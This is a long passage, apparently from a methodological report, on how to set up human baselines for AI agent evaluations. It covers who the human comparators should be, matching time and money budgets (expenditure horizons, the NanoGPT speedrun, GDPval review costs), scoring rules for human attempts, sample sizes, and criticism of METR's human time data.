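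The expert, or the AI model in the expert's place, described an experiment in words. The same coder, Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, then wrote the code for every experiment, ran it and reported the results without being told whether a person or a model had designed the experiment. Another AI model screened the proposals and rejected any so vague that it left research decisions to the coder. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

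Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by the chip time needed to reach a given result. If the experts' best attempt needs 20 hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's efficiency is 2. Opus 5.5's efficiency was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which the researchers calculated partly through a chain of reference models. The quality of its final result was 1.14 times the experts' (1.01 to 1.31), a smaller lead. Opus 5.5 was therefore better than these experts at planning and interpreting this kind of experiment.

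Dividing the work between a researcher and a coder could have put some participants at a disadvantage. The division made little difference to Opus 4.8, whose efficiency was 0.84 with a separate coder and 0.80 when it did both jobs. The evaluators ran no such check on the human experts, who may be used to writing their own code and looking through it for clues. The experts also seem to have been learning the format while the evaluators were measuring them. In the best expert attempts, the screening model rejected between five and six of about 49 proposals per attempt, compared with about one proposal in every two attempts by Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the human rejections were for vagueness, and the rejection rate across all human attempts was 69% lower in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no chip time, so they didn't directly lower the experts'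 efficiency, but a practice task would have removed the doubt about whether learning the format affected their results.

The specification is unusually thorough, down to the version number of Claude Code. Its weak point is the ban on AI help with designing and interpreting experiments, because such help is hard to separate from permitted uses. An expert might ask a chatbot to explain a paper, and the explanation might suggest the next experiment. The rule is also hard to enforce over the median of 67 hours that the experts worked.

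These experts also had stronger backgrounds than an assisted specialist and less help from AI. The result does not show that Opus 5.5 would beat a researcher who could discuss each experiment with an AI model, especially if that model were Opus 5.5.

### Agents as optional tools: Workspace-Bench

In *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave people something closer to free choice. The benchmark includes more than 20,000 computer files made for five imaginary employees, including a logistics manager and a software developer. Many tasks require finding the right files among old drafts and near-duplicates, for example to write a product strategy from sales data, catalogues and shipping records. An AI judge grades each result against a checklist averaging about 19 items.

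Twenty domain experts worked on a 100-task version of the benchmark. They received only the instructions and the files, and could use agents as tools. They satisfied 80.7% of the checklist items. Of 15 agents working alone, the best, GLM-5.1 in the DeepAgent scaffold, satisfied about 60%, and the average across agents was 45%. The agents' average fell from 51% on easy tasks to 36% on hard ones, while the experts' results did not decline much.

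A 20-point gap is large enough to reasonably conclude that these experts, with whatever help they used, did this work much better than those agents did alone. The reason is much less clear. Tang and colleagues credit the experts' ability to see how files relate to one another, which is plausible, but the study had no group of experts working without agents. The experts might have scored 80% by themselves, or they might have delegated most of the searching and corrected the results.

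The description of the human baseline doesn't specify which agents and versions the experts used, how much time they had or how experienced they were with such tools. The experts could have had better tools than any of the agents in the comparison, none of which ran an Anthropic model. If so, part of the gap comes from the tools. The agents in the comparison also date from May 2026, and developers have since released considerably stronger models, so the 60% no longer shows what agents can do alone.

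Tang and colleagues also label the 80.7% inconsistently. They describe it in some places as the result of people working with agents and in others as the "human expert level". A reader who saw only the second description would take it for an unaided baseline.

### Objections to the middle standard

All three baselines leave room for interpretation. "Competent" and "current" could describe many different people, so a sceptic could call the assisted specialist arbitrary. "No AI" and "the best of everything" look like more natural stopping points, but an "unaided expert" could be a contractor or a maintainer, and the best team is only the best that anybody has tried.

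The evaluator can also survey people who hold the job about which tools they used last month and what they used them for, then build the specification from the typical answers. If a choice is still in doubt, such as whether to give specialists last year's assistant or this year's, a few people can attempt the task under the alternative. If the agent trails both groups, the choice makes no difference to the decision. If it beats one group and loses to the other, readers need to know that the conclusion depends on the choice.

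A more serious weakness is that the baseline is hard to reproduce. Companies often update their AI products and withdraw old models, so another evaluator may be unable to repeat the baseline a year later. Scores also vary between people with the same tools and the same task. In *AppSci-Bench*, two such people differed by about 0.17 on average, which is four times the gap between the human and model averages. Recruiting more people would make the human average steadier.

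The evaluator can fix the tool versions, save the complete session logs and publish the settings. Using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, in a fixed scaffold would also help. Another evaluator could then run the same tool years later, though few professionals may use it. Realism matters more than repeatability to a company making one decision this year, but an open-weight model may be worth the loss of realism in a benchmark that researchers will cite for several years.

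The third complaint is that the standard credits people with work that AI did. This complaint is justified if the question is how close a system is to human ability. An employer has less reason to care how much of the specialist's score came from AI, because the agent would replace both the specialist and the tools. For that employer, a baseline without the tools would overstate the benefit of switching to the agent.

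The evaluator can prevent most of the confusion by running the specialist's AI tool alone on the same tasks and reporting its score beside the baseline. If the tool scores 55 on the billing task and the programmer scores 65 with it, readers can see that the 65 doesn't measure unaided skill. The extra run costs little, and it would have cleared up much of the uncertainty about the Workspace-Bench result.

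### A specification for the billing task

The company in the billing example would compare the new agent with its own programmers as they work now, so the previous-generation rule fits best. An evaluator could write the following before recruiting anyone.

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Field expertise | Working programmers with three to ten years' experience, including at least one year on billing or accounting software. Each has fixed a small invoicing fault in a 30-minute work sample. |
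| Skill with AI | Daily use of a coding assistant for at least six months, according to its usage log. Each has found a planted mistake in an agent's work. |
| Familiarity | Between six months and three years on this billing program. Nobody has seen the complaints file or worked on the new tariff. |
| Ordinary tools | The programmer's usual editor and debugger, the company's automatic tests and documentation, and web search, including any AI-written answers at the top of the results. |
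| AI tools | Claude Code, version 2.1.201, with Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, which the company's programmers already use. |
| Not allowed | The new agent, any other AI model, and help from colleagues. |
| Practice | One working day on last year's complaints, in the same environment as the real task. The scores don't count. |
| Delegation | The assistant may do any step. The programmer must read every change to an invoice calculation before submitting it, as company policy requires. |
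| Task conditions | The same code, complaints, instructions and eight-hour limit as the agent. |
| Records | Screen recordings and complete logs of the assistant's sessions. |
| Extra run | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on the same task, without a programmer. |
| Label for the result | "The company's billing programmers with Claude Code (Opus 4.8), November 2026" |

If the company doesn't have enough programmers who meet the familiarity requirement, the evaluator could recruit outside programmers and give them two days to learn the code. The outsiders will probably score lower than the company's own staff, so an agent that loses to them would almost certainly lose to the staff as well. But if the agent beats the outsiders by a few points, the company still won't know whether it is better than the staff.

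## Giving people and agents comparable time and money

The specification for the billing task gives the programmer and the agent the same eight hours. That roughly fixes the programmer's cost, at several hundred dollars in wages, but hardly limits the agent's. One agent might use $5 of computing in that time, and a hundred copies working in parallel might use $500. Equal time is the right rule when a deadline matters, such as when the invoices have to go out tomorrow. A company choosing between staff and agents usually cares more about what each can do for the same money.

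### Why one budget can mislead

Evaluators need to compare people and agents at more than one matched budget, because their scores rise with spending at different rates. A score curve shows the score reached at each amount of time or money spent. Here, s_A(x) is the agent's score with a budget of x dollars, and s_H(x) is the score of people with the same budget.

In most tests so far, agents improve quickly and then level off, while people improve slowly but for longer. An evaluator will therefore find agents ahead at a small budget and people ahead at a large one. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents made most of their gains early and typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, they spent a disproportionate amount of computing on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments.

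Cunningham (2026) suggests a reason in *Expenditure on Agents*. For most tasks, an agent can either do the work more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all. If a large project consists of many such tasks, the agent finishes the ones it can do for very little money, and spending more achieves almost nothing. A person is slower on the easy parts but can keep making progress.

Spending on agents is therefore a poor guide to their value. Suppose a firm chooses its spending E to maximise V − E, where V is the value the agent produces. It stops when another dollar of spending adds only one dollar of value. At that point, E/V equals the elasticity of value with respect to spending, which is the percentage rise in value from a 1% rise in spending. If the elasticity is 0.1, the firm gets an average of $10 of value for each dollar it spends, even if the agent takes up a small share of its budget.

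Newer agents may no longer plateau early. Jaffe and Sherburn report that in TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved further after the first 30 of their 40 chip hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a new agent will stop improving at the same budget as an older one.

Evaluators should tell people and agents in advance how much time and money they will have. Someone with a week will plan differently from someone with a day, so a person's score after the first day of a week-long attempt may be lower than if they had been given only one day.

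### Four ways to compare the curves

In July 2026, METR described several ways to reduce the two curves to one number. In the formulas below, s_H⁻¹(s) is the smallest budget with which people reach score s, and s_A⁻¹(s) is the same for the agent.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent expenditure | s_H⁻¹(s_A(b)) | What people would have to spend to match the agent's score at a chosen budget b |
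| Expenditure horizon | sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)} | The largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people |
| Maximum saving | max over x of [s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x] | The most that using the agent can save for the same result |
| Relative cost at a fixed score | s_H⁻¹(s) / s_A⁻¹(s) | How many times as much people spend as the agent to reach the score s |

The "sup" in the expenditure horizon stands for supremum, the upper limit of a set. If the agent wins at every budget, the set has no upper limit and the horizon is undefined, or infinite. An evaluator who stopped testing at $10,000 with the agent still winning could report only that the horizon is above $10,000. The horizon is also unstable if the two curves are nearly parallel where they cross, because a small error in either curve moves the crossing a long way.

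Human-equivalent expenditure is cheaper to measure because it needs only one agent budget. It is undefined if the agent scores higher than people do at any budget, and it can change a lot with the choice of b.

The maximum saving has the same problem with scores that people can't reach, and it can also grow without limit. Suppose an agent always needs half as much money as people to reach the same score. It saves $100 on a $200 job and $1 million on a $2 million job, so there is no maximum. The relative cost stays at 2, and it remains useful when agents outscore people at every budget. But it requires a score that both sides can reach, and it usually depends on which score the evaluator picks.

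On some work, agents may already outperform experts at every budget. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts at an average cost of $282 per run, while an expert cost $9,123 on average. An expert with only $282 would presumably have done worse than one with $9,123, and an agent with $9,123 could stop after spending $282. On these averages, the experts would not be ahead at any budget between those two amounts.

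The factor of 1.8 in METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 is a ratio of the hours of active human work needed to reach the same score. The ratio in dollars would differ if one model cost more to run than the other.

### The same agent against two people

Each of these metrics depends on who s_H describes. Consider an invented task, separate from the billing one but also scored out of 100. With x dollars, the agent scores

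s_A(x) = 60(1 − e^(−x/100))

so it approaches 60 points but never gets past them. An unaided expert earns $75 an hour and gains 10 points every two hours, or 10 points per $150. An assisted specialist earns the same and uses $5 of AI tools an hour, but gains 18 points every two hours, or 18 points per $160. Both keep up this pace until they reach 100.

| Budget | Agent | Unaided expert | Assisted specialist |
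|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 37.9 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| $600 | 59.9 | 40.0 | 67.5 |
| $1,000 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |

With a budget of $100, the agent scores far above both the expert and the specialist, but at $1,000 it scores below both. At $600, which pays for a day of the expert's time, it beats the expert by 20 points and trails the specialist by almost 8.

To find the expenditure horizon, the evaluator sets the two scores equal. The expert's score is 10x/150, or x/15, so the curves cross where

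60(1 − e^(−x/100)) = x/15

x = 900(1 − e^(−x/100))

Apart from x = 0, where nobody has spent or scored anything, the solution is very close to $900, since at that budget e^(−9) is about 0.0001 and the right-hand side is $899.89. The horizon is therefore nearly the same as what the expert spends to earn 60 points.

The specialist's score is 18x/160, or 0.1125x, so the equation becomes

x = 533.33(1 − e^(−x/100))

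Here the agent's score is still slightly below 60 points when the curves cross. Substituting x = 533 into the right-hand side gives 530.7, and substituting 530.7 gives almost the same value. The same agent's horizon against the specialist is therefore about $531, or 41% shorter.

The maximum saving falls by more, from $580 against the expert to $266 against the specialist. It occurs where another dollar gains as many points from the agent as from the person. For the expert, 0.6e^(−x/100) = 1/15, so x = 100 ln 9, or about $220. The agent has 53.3 points by then, and the expert would charge $800 for the same score. If the expert can carry on from the agent's work, a manager with a larger budget should switch to the expert after spending $220 on the agent. For the specialist, the same calculation gives an agent budget of $167.

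| Metric | Against the unaided expert | Against the assisted specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Expenditure horizon | $900 | $531 |
| Human-equivalent expenditure of a $200 agent run | $778 | $461 |
| Maximum saving | $580 | $266 |
| Relative cost at 50 points | 4.2 | 2.5 |

### Measuring the curves on NanoGPT

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps.

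For the human curve, METR estimated the labour cost of a 1% speedup. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken them 142 hours. The records added up to a 9.8% speedup, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. After scaling these estimates up to match the contributors' own, METR arrived at about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

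This figure is very rough. Among the six records, the time per 1% ranged from about 4 hours to 53. The AI model estimated around 7 hours for one record, but the contributor remembered spending 40. The calculation also leaves out some 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking about and discussing ideas over the year. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the six records took on average. People have also used AI for some contributions to the speedrun, so the human curve doesn't measure only unaided work.

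METR then gave six AI models one run each, starting from the record of March 2026. Each run could last five days and cost up to $10,000, including the use of 32 high-end chips. The agents' own measurements overstated their progress because they kept whichever solutions had happened to run fastest. METR timed those solutions again and found that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no progress, while GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest.

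Even these horizons may be too high. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected others as too brittle. But the starting record already included some work by agents, which probably left fewer easy gains.

METR also calculated the horizons with different assumptions about the human cost.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
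|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

In the invented example, the agent's horizon fell by 41% when the person gained points 1.7 times as cheaply. Here, a person who is 2.5 times as cheap cuts Opus 4.8's horizon by 96% and puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. Most of the agents' gains cost too much to match the cheaper person's, so the curves cross much earlier. METR argues that such changes leave the ranking of models roughly the same, but the ranking was already uncertain because each model had only one run.

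A specialist with good AI tools might well achieve a 1% speedup for $1,000, which would almost eliminate the agents' lead. METR did not measure people working with AI, so this is unknown. It drew a curve for them above the other two, but labelled it a hypothetical illustration. METR expects this result if people use AI efficiently, but acknowledges that AI slowed developers down in its own earlier trial.

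The Decoder's news article *METR introduces a new metric* calls the missing measurement perhaps the study's biggest limitation and notes that METR did not test newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR (2026) has since used a constrained version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to evaluate Opus 5.5. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on its strong performance in the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. The July horizons are therefore out of date as a measure of what agents can do, although the method still applies.

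### What to count on each side

Budgets are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of cost. An evaluator could start from the following list.

| Cost | For people | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | All paid hours, including failed attempts and time spent waiting for AI | Hours that people spend supervising it |
| Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge | Any AI tools that the people use | Every call to a model, including failed runs and helper models |
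| Experiments | Chips, software and data | The same items at the same prices |
| Checking | A reviewer's time | A reviewer's time |
| Preparation | Training and practice | The labour of building the scaffold and writing prompts |

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs. If METR had counted only tokens, the agents would have appeared to cost between a tenth and a third as much. Its human curve leaves out computing costs because the two contributors had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records. The omission probably made little difference here, but it could matter when people also run large experiments.

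An agent's costs also depend on how well its scaffold is built. Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of the model that designed the experiments about fivefold, without affecting its performance, through a minor change that let it reuse text it had already processed. Evaluators who skip such work will overstate the agent's cost, but if they do it, they have to count the engineer's time.

The engineer's time is a fixed cost, so the evaluator has to decide how many tasks to spread it over. If building a scaffold takes 40 hours at $75 an hour, it adds $3,000 to the cost of a single task, or $30 per task if spread over a hundred. A company that will use the agent every day can reasonably spread the cost over many tasks, as long as the number is realistic.

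Fixed costs can eliminate an agent's advantage. Suppose that in the invented example, preparation and checking add $300 per task to the agent's costs but nothing to the people's. Before these costs, the agent saved at most $266 compared with the assisted specialist, so it now loses to the specialist at every budget. It saved up to $580 compared with the unaided expert, so it still wins that comparison at budgets between about $349 and $898. The horizon against the unaided expert falls only from $900 to $898, although the agent no longer wins on small jobs. The evaluator should therefore publish the whole curve along with the horizon.

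The assisted specialist's AI use is the easiest cost to overlook on the human side. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated software teams of developers and agents, and found a median ratio of agent costs to developer costs of 0.32 in the best teams. This simulated ratio is well above the $5 of tools per $75 of wages in the invented example. At 0.32, the specialist would use $24 of AI tools an hour, and the agent's horizon would rise from $531 to about $659.

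Checking was also a large expense in the simulation. On average, 61% of the agent budget went to agents that audited security, reviewed code or developed tests, and 28% to agents that wrote features.

### Adding review and rework to the cost

Checking and correction can take up most of what an agent appears to save. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, calculated this for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. In their basic scenario, an expert has the model attempt the task, reviews the result and does the whole task again if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

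C = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the expert's review, H is the cost of the expert doing the task, and w is the model's win rate, meaning how often human graders preferred its work to an expert's.

H averaged $361 and R averaged $86. GPT-5's output cost about 76 cents, and the expert's work cost 474 times as much. But GPT-5 won only 39% of the time, so the expected cost of the whole process was 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307. Having the expert do the task from the start cost only 1.18 times as much as that. The expert's work cost 5,172 times as much as the older GPT-4o's output, but GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so the process with GPT-4o cost more than the expert alone.

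Under this formula, using the model saves money only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 24% for GPT-5's costs. As win rates improve, the cost of review becomes the main limit on the saving. Even if the model always won, its work would still need the $86 review, so the process could never be more than about 4.2 times as cheap.

The expert can also let the model try up to n times before taking over:

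C_n = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)^n]/w + (1 − w)^n × H

As n increases, this approaches (M + R)/w, or about $222 for GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues think the formula overstates the cost of using the model, because experts would improve their prompts and review faster with practice. But the formula assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every attempt. If the model fails because it can't do the task, the expert will review several failed attempts and then do the work anyway.

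Two other simplifications make the model look too expensive. The calculation assumes that experts start again whenever the model's result is worse than their own, but they would often accept or correct a slightly worse one, and graders most commonly rated GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but subpar. It also assumes that the expert's own work needs no review. However, the formula leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, which makes the model look too cheap, and graders considered roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic. H is also uncertain because the experts reported their own hours, which Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied by the median wage for the occupation. These experts had 14 years of experience on average and would normally earn more.

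H is also the cost of an unaided expert. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, used separate records for experts working with and without AI on the same 220 tasks. The time with AI includes prompting, monitoring, correction and waiting for output. An employer whose staff already use AI should replace H with the cost of an expert working with AI. If AI tools had cut the cost of an expert's work from $361 to, say, $250 per task, the process with GPT-5 would cost about $239. The saving per task would fall from $54 to $11. It would probably fall further, because GPT-5 would win less often if the tools also improved the experts' work.

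## Scoring the people and testing the difference

Once people and agents have comparable budgets, the evaluator still has to run the sessions, grade the work and combine a handful of attempts into one score. How the evaluator does this can determine who appears to be ahead. In *AppSci-Bench*, people lead the model by 12 points on a 100-point scale, lead it by 4 or trail it by 4, depending on how the evaluator combines two human attempts at each task.

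### Running the sessions

People and agents should get the same instructions, files, time limit and scorer. The Human Agent tool, part of the Inspect software from UK AISI (the British AI Security Institute), handles much of this, but only if the task's data contains the full instructions. Many developers put some of the instructions in the scaffold, where a person wouldn't see them. One set of hacking exercises had to be rewritten for this reason before people could attempt it.

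In Inspect, a baseliner who quits leaves an empty answer, which the scorer will presumably mark wrong, so an agent that gives up should be scored the same way. An optional command, off by default, lets the baseliner check a provisional score while working. The evaluator should turn it on only if the agent can check its score too.

Inspect records the terminal, where the baseliner types commands. If the baseliner opens a chatbot in an ordinary web browser, the recording won't show it. For assisted specialists, the evaluator therefore needs a separate log of every AI call, with the time, the model and version, the request, the reply and the cost. This is easiest to collect if each baseliner gets new accounts for the permitted tools. The evaluator can use the log to check whether people followed the rules on delegation and to include tool costs in a matched budget.

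The same rule for technical failures should apply to people and agents. METR removes an agent's spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks before the real test, and restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks. A baseliner whose computer crashes should also get a new session. The evaluator should decide in advance which failures qualify, because it is easy to find an excuse for a bad result afterwards.

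A person or AI model grading the work shouldn't know who produced it. The evaluator can remove names and the comments that coding assistants leave behind, but a grader may still recognise an agent's style. To check for this, the evaluator can ask graders to guess the source of each piece. If they are usually right, the grading wasn't blind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to report how far human graders agree with each other. If two graders often differ by 10 points on the same work, a 5-point gap between a person and an agent may only reflect which grader scored which piece.

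### How the combining rule moves the baseline

Suppose human scores on a task follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of attempts score between 45 and 75. The expected best score from two attempts is 60 + 15/√π, or about 68, and the expected best score keeps rising as more people take part.

| Human attempts | Expected average | Expected best |
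|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 68 |
| 3 | 60 | 73 |
| 5 | 60 | 77 |

On these expected scores, an agent that averages 70 would beat the best of two people but lose to the best of three, although nobody's ability has changed. Taking the best attempt is reasonable if an organisation would commission several and could tell which was best. But five attempts use five times the budget of one, so the agent should also get five attempts and be scored on its best.

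Jaffe and Sherburn use the best human attempt on each TasteVal task but average a model's six runs. For their efficiency measure, the human reference at each score is whichever attempt reached it with the least chip time, so it can combine one expert's fast start with another's strong finish. These choices favour the experts, which makes Opus 5.5's lead over them more impressive. They also make the baseline depend on the recruitment budget, because adding an expert can raise it but never lower it.

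*AppSci-Bench* publishes both human attempts at each task, so readers can apply whichever rule they prefer. Averaged over the seven tasks, the results are:

| Human attempt counted on each task | People | Opus 4.8 | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | 0.66 | 0.54 | +0.12 |
| The average of the two | 0.58 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| The worse of the two | 0.49 | 0.54 | −0.04 |

For each test case, the benchmark's main ranking of models uses the lowest score from three separately built products. That suits a business that needs reliable results, but the scores aren't comparable with a human average.

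When each task is attempted only once, there are no scores to combine. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divided 234 troubleshooting tasks from telecoms networks among five experts, about 47 each. The experts found the cause of the fault in 102 of 126 cases (81%) and correctly reconstructed the route that traffic takes in 104 of 108 (96%), spending 40 to 60 minutes on each task. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, scored 48% on finding the cause and 88% on reconstructing the route, also with one attempt per task.

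This treats the two sides fairly and spreads a limited budget over many tasks. But when an expert fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the task was hard or the expert was weak. Yan and colleagues also kept only tasks that an author and a reviewer agreed were solvable, which left 234 of 359 candidates. The experts would probably score lower on an unfiltered set of network faults.

METR combines people's times instead of their scores, using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people need 2, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is about 5 hours and the ordinary average is 7.3. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times are roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts agents' success better. METR (2026) estimates that the ordinary average would make its task lengths about 25% longer, a smaller difference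 than in this example.

### What happens to failed attempts

METR's geometric mean leaves out failed attempts. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish, in 3 and 5 hours, and the other three give up after 8 hours. The mean includes only the 3-hour and 5-hour attempts.

| Treatment of the three failures | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 3.9 hours |
| Count each as at least 8 hours | At least 6.0 hours |
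| Divide all the hours worked by the number of successes | 16 hours |

Dropping failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which makes an agent's time horizon look too short as well. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They dropped the failures anyway because many had little to do with the task's difficulty. Their payment scheme gave people a reason to guess quickly, or to abandon a hard task for one where they expected to earn more. Counting every failure would treat those decisions as evidence that the task is long.

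When Kwa and colleagues applied the agents' method to the people, counting failures, the baseliners' time horizon was about 1.5 hours. METR had paid them for up to 8 hours per task. The researchers consider the figure artificially low for the reasons above, but it shows how differently METR's method treats people and agents. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the same paper, so by this measure it had already surpassed the baseliners.

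Evaluators can still use failed attempts. Survival analysis, a statistical method from medical research, can treat a failed 8-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than 8 hours. METR expects this would increase the measured lengths. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adjusted task lengths for the human success rate where it had the data. Neither method distinguishes people who were stuck from people who were bored, so the evaluator should ask them why they stopped.

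Dropping an agent's failures, by contrast, favours the agent. Suppose six of an agent's ten runs produce working results that average 70 points, and the other four produce nothing. Its average is 70 if the evaluator counts only the successful runs, but 42 if the failures count as zero. If people average 60 over all their attempts, counting the failures turns the agent's 10-point lead into an 18-point deficit.

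A company could sometimes achieve the 70 by running the agent again whenever it visibly fails. It would need 1.67 runs per working result on average, and all of those runs should count toward the agent's budget. Rerunning doesn't help when the agent returns something that looks finished but is wrong.

*AppSci-Bench* makes this kind of comparison between all the human attempts and three successful builds by Opus 4.8. The size of the advantage depends on how many builds failed. Every model in the study, including Opus 4.8, sometimes built products that failed the interface or execution checks.

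### The dispute over METR's human data

METR's human times have attracted more criticism than any other baseline in the field, partly because so many forecasts rely on them. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the data are too poor to support any conclusion. METR didn't comment before the article appeared, but it has addressed most of the same points elsewhere.

Witkin calculates that METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people its staff knew professionally, and some of those people did several tasks. A group this small and unrepresentative can't stand for "humans", or even for software engineers. METR agrees that its tasks have few baselines, and says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. It doesn't claim that the baseliners represent everyone, but its short summaries of the results often omit that qualification.

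Another objection is that baseliners were paid $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Witkin thinks the speed bonus was too unlikely to counteract this, since only the fastest person on each task received it. But if each task had only about three people, each had on average about a one-in-three chance of winning. The bonus equalled the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task. At $80 an hour and an average of five hours, it was $400, so a one-in-three chance of it was worth about $133. Working an extra hour would earn $80 but might lose the bonus. The pay scheme may have slowed some people down, but it is hard to say by how much.

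The point about context is stronger. METR's own staff fixed problems in their code much faster than contractors did, and Witkin concludes from this that the human times are inflated, possibly by a lot. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for a professional doing familiar work. They are defensible as times for newcomers, but saying that an agent "does five hours of human work" without mentioning that the human was a newcomer overstates the result.

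METR usually argues that errors in the human times matter little for the trend. If every time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve all the horizons, but they would still double at the same rate. Witkin replies that the errors may grow with the length of the task, because a specialist might save far more time on a long task than on a short one. That would make progress look faster than it was. METR answers that its longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even errors of this kind wouldn't change the doubling time much.

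A rough calculation supports METR on the long-run trend. Suppose specialists would do the longest tasks five times as fast as the baseliners and the shortest ones at the same speed, with the speedup growing steadily in between. The longest task would then take 2,000 times as long as the shortest instead of 10,000 times, a range of 11 doublings instead of 13.3. The doubling time would rise from seven months to about eight and a half, which is still very fast.

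Recent measurements are less reliable because they depend on long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR concedes that if it misjudged the times for the other 26, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

Witkin is also right that METR's published confidence intervals leave out the variation in human times. METR (2026) has since estimated that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Averaging three attempts would narrow the range for attempts to a factor of about 1.8. The longest measured times are probably too long, since some tasks rank among the longest partly because their baseliners happened to be slow. Correcting for this might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't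 rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%.

The criticism doesn't justify Witkin's recommendation to discard the data. METR's results are good evidence that agents improved quickly on this kind of task, but poor evidence that a particular agent matches a particular kind of professional, which is what most people want a human baseline to show.

### How many people are enough

The measured gap between people and an agent depends partly on chance: another group of people would have different abilities, other tasks would suit one side better, and the same person or agent does better on some days or runs than on others. A confidence interval covers only the kinds of variation that the evaluator included when calculating it.

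For a single task, the usual 95% interval for the human average is the sample average plus or minus t·s/√n, where n is the number of people, s is the standard deviation of their scores and t is a multiplier that is very large for tiny samples. If s is 15, the intervals are:

| Baseliners | 95% interval around the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | ± 135 points |
| 5 | ± 19 points |
| 10 | ± 11 points |
| 20 | ± 7 points |
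| 40 | ± 5 points |

An interval of ±135 on a 100-point scale means two people's scores provide almost no information about specialists in general. Two scores can be close by luck, so they don't show how much specialists vary either.

Adding tasks can't make up for testing too few people. If two specialists each do 50 tasks, their good and bad days will largely average out. But if specialists' underlying ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of two of them has a standard error of about 7 points, however many tasks they do. An agent that beats these two specialists therefore hasn't been shown to beat specialists in general.

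The two *CTBench* results illustrate the difference. Yan and colleagues report standard errors for the agent, covering variation between tasks, of 4.5 points on finding faults and 3.2 on reconstructing routes. The same calculation for the experts gives about 3.5 and 1.8. The 33-point gap in finding faults is almost six times its combined standard error, so it would very probably remain with different experts. The 8-point gap in reconstructing routes is only 2.3 times its standard error. If accuracy varies by even 5 points between experts, the added uncertainty from having only five of them would bring that ratio below two.

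*TasteVal* also leaves variation between people out of its intervals. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated their results many times on random selections of the tasks and model runs, but kept the human reference fixed. The interval around Opus 5.5's efficiency therefore applies only to the comparison with these particular human attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn found a large variance in human performance, so an interval that accounted for differences between experts could be considerably wider.

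The easiest way to get a more precise comparison is to give both sides the same tasks and analyse the difference on each one. Some tasks are hard for everybody, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty. In *AppSci-Bench*, people lead the model by an average of 4 points. The standard error of that lead is about 13 points if the human and model scores are treated as unrelated groups, but about 6 if the differences on the seven tasks are used. The 95% interval then runs from a 10-point lead for the model to an 18-point lead for the people, so the study doesn't establish which is better. Even this interval would be too narrow if the same few people did several of the tasks.

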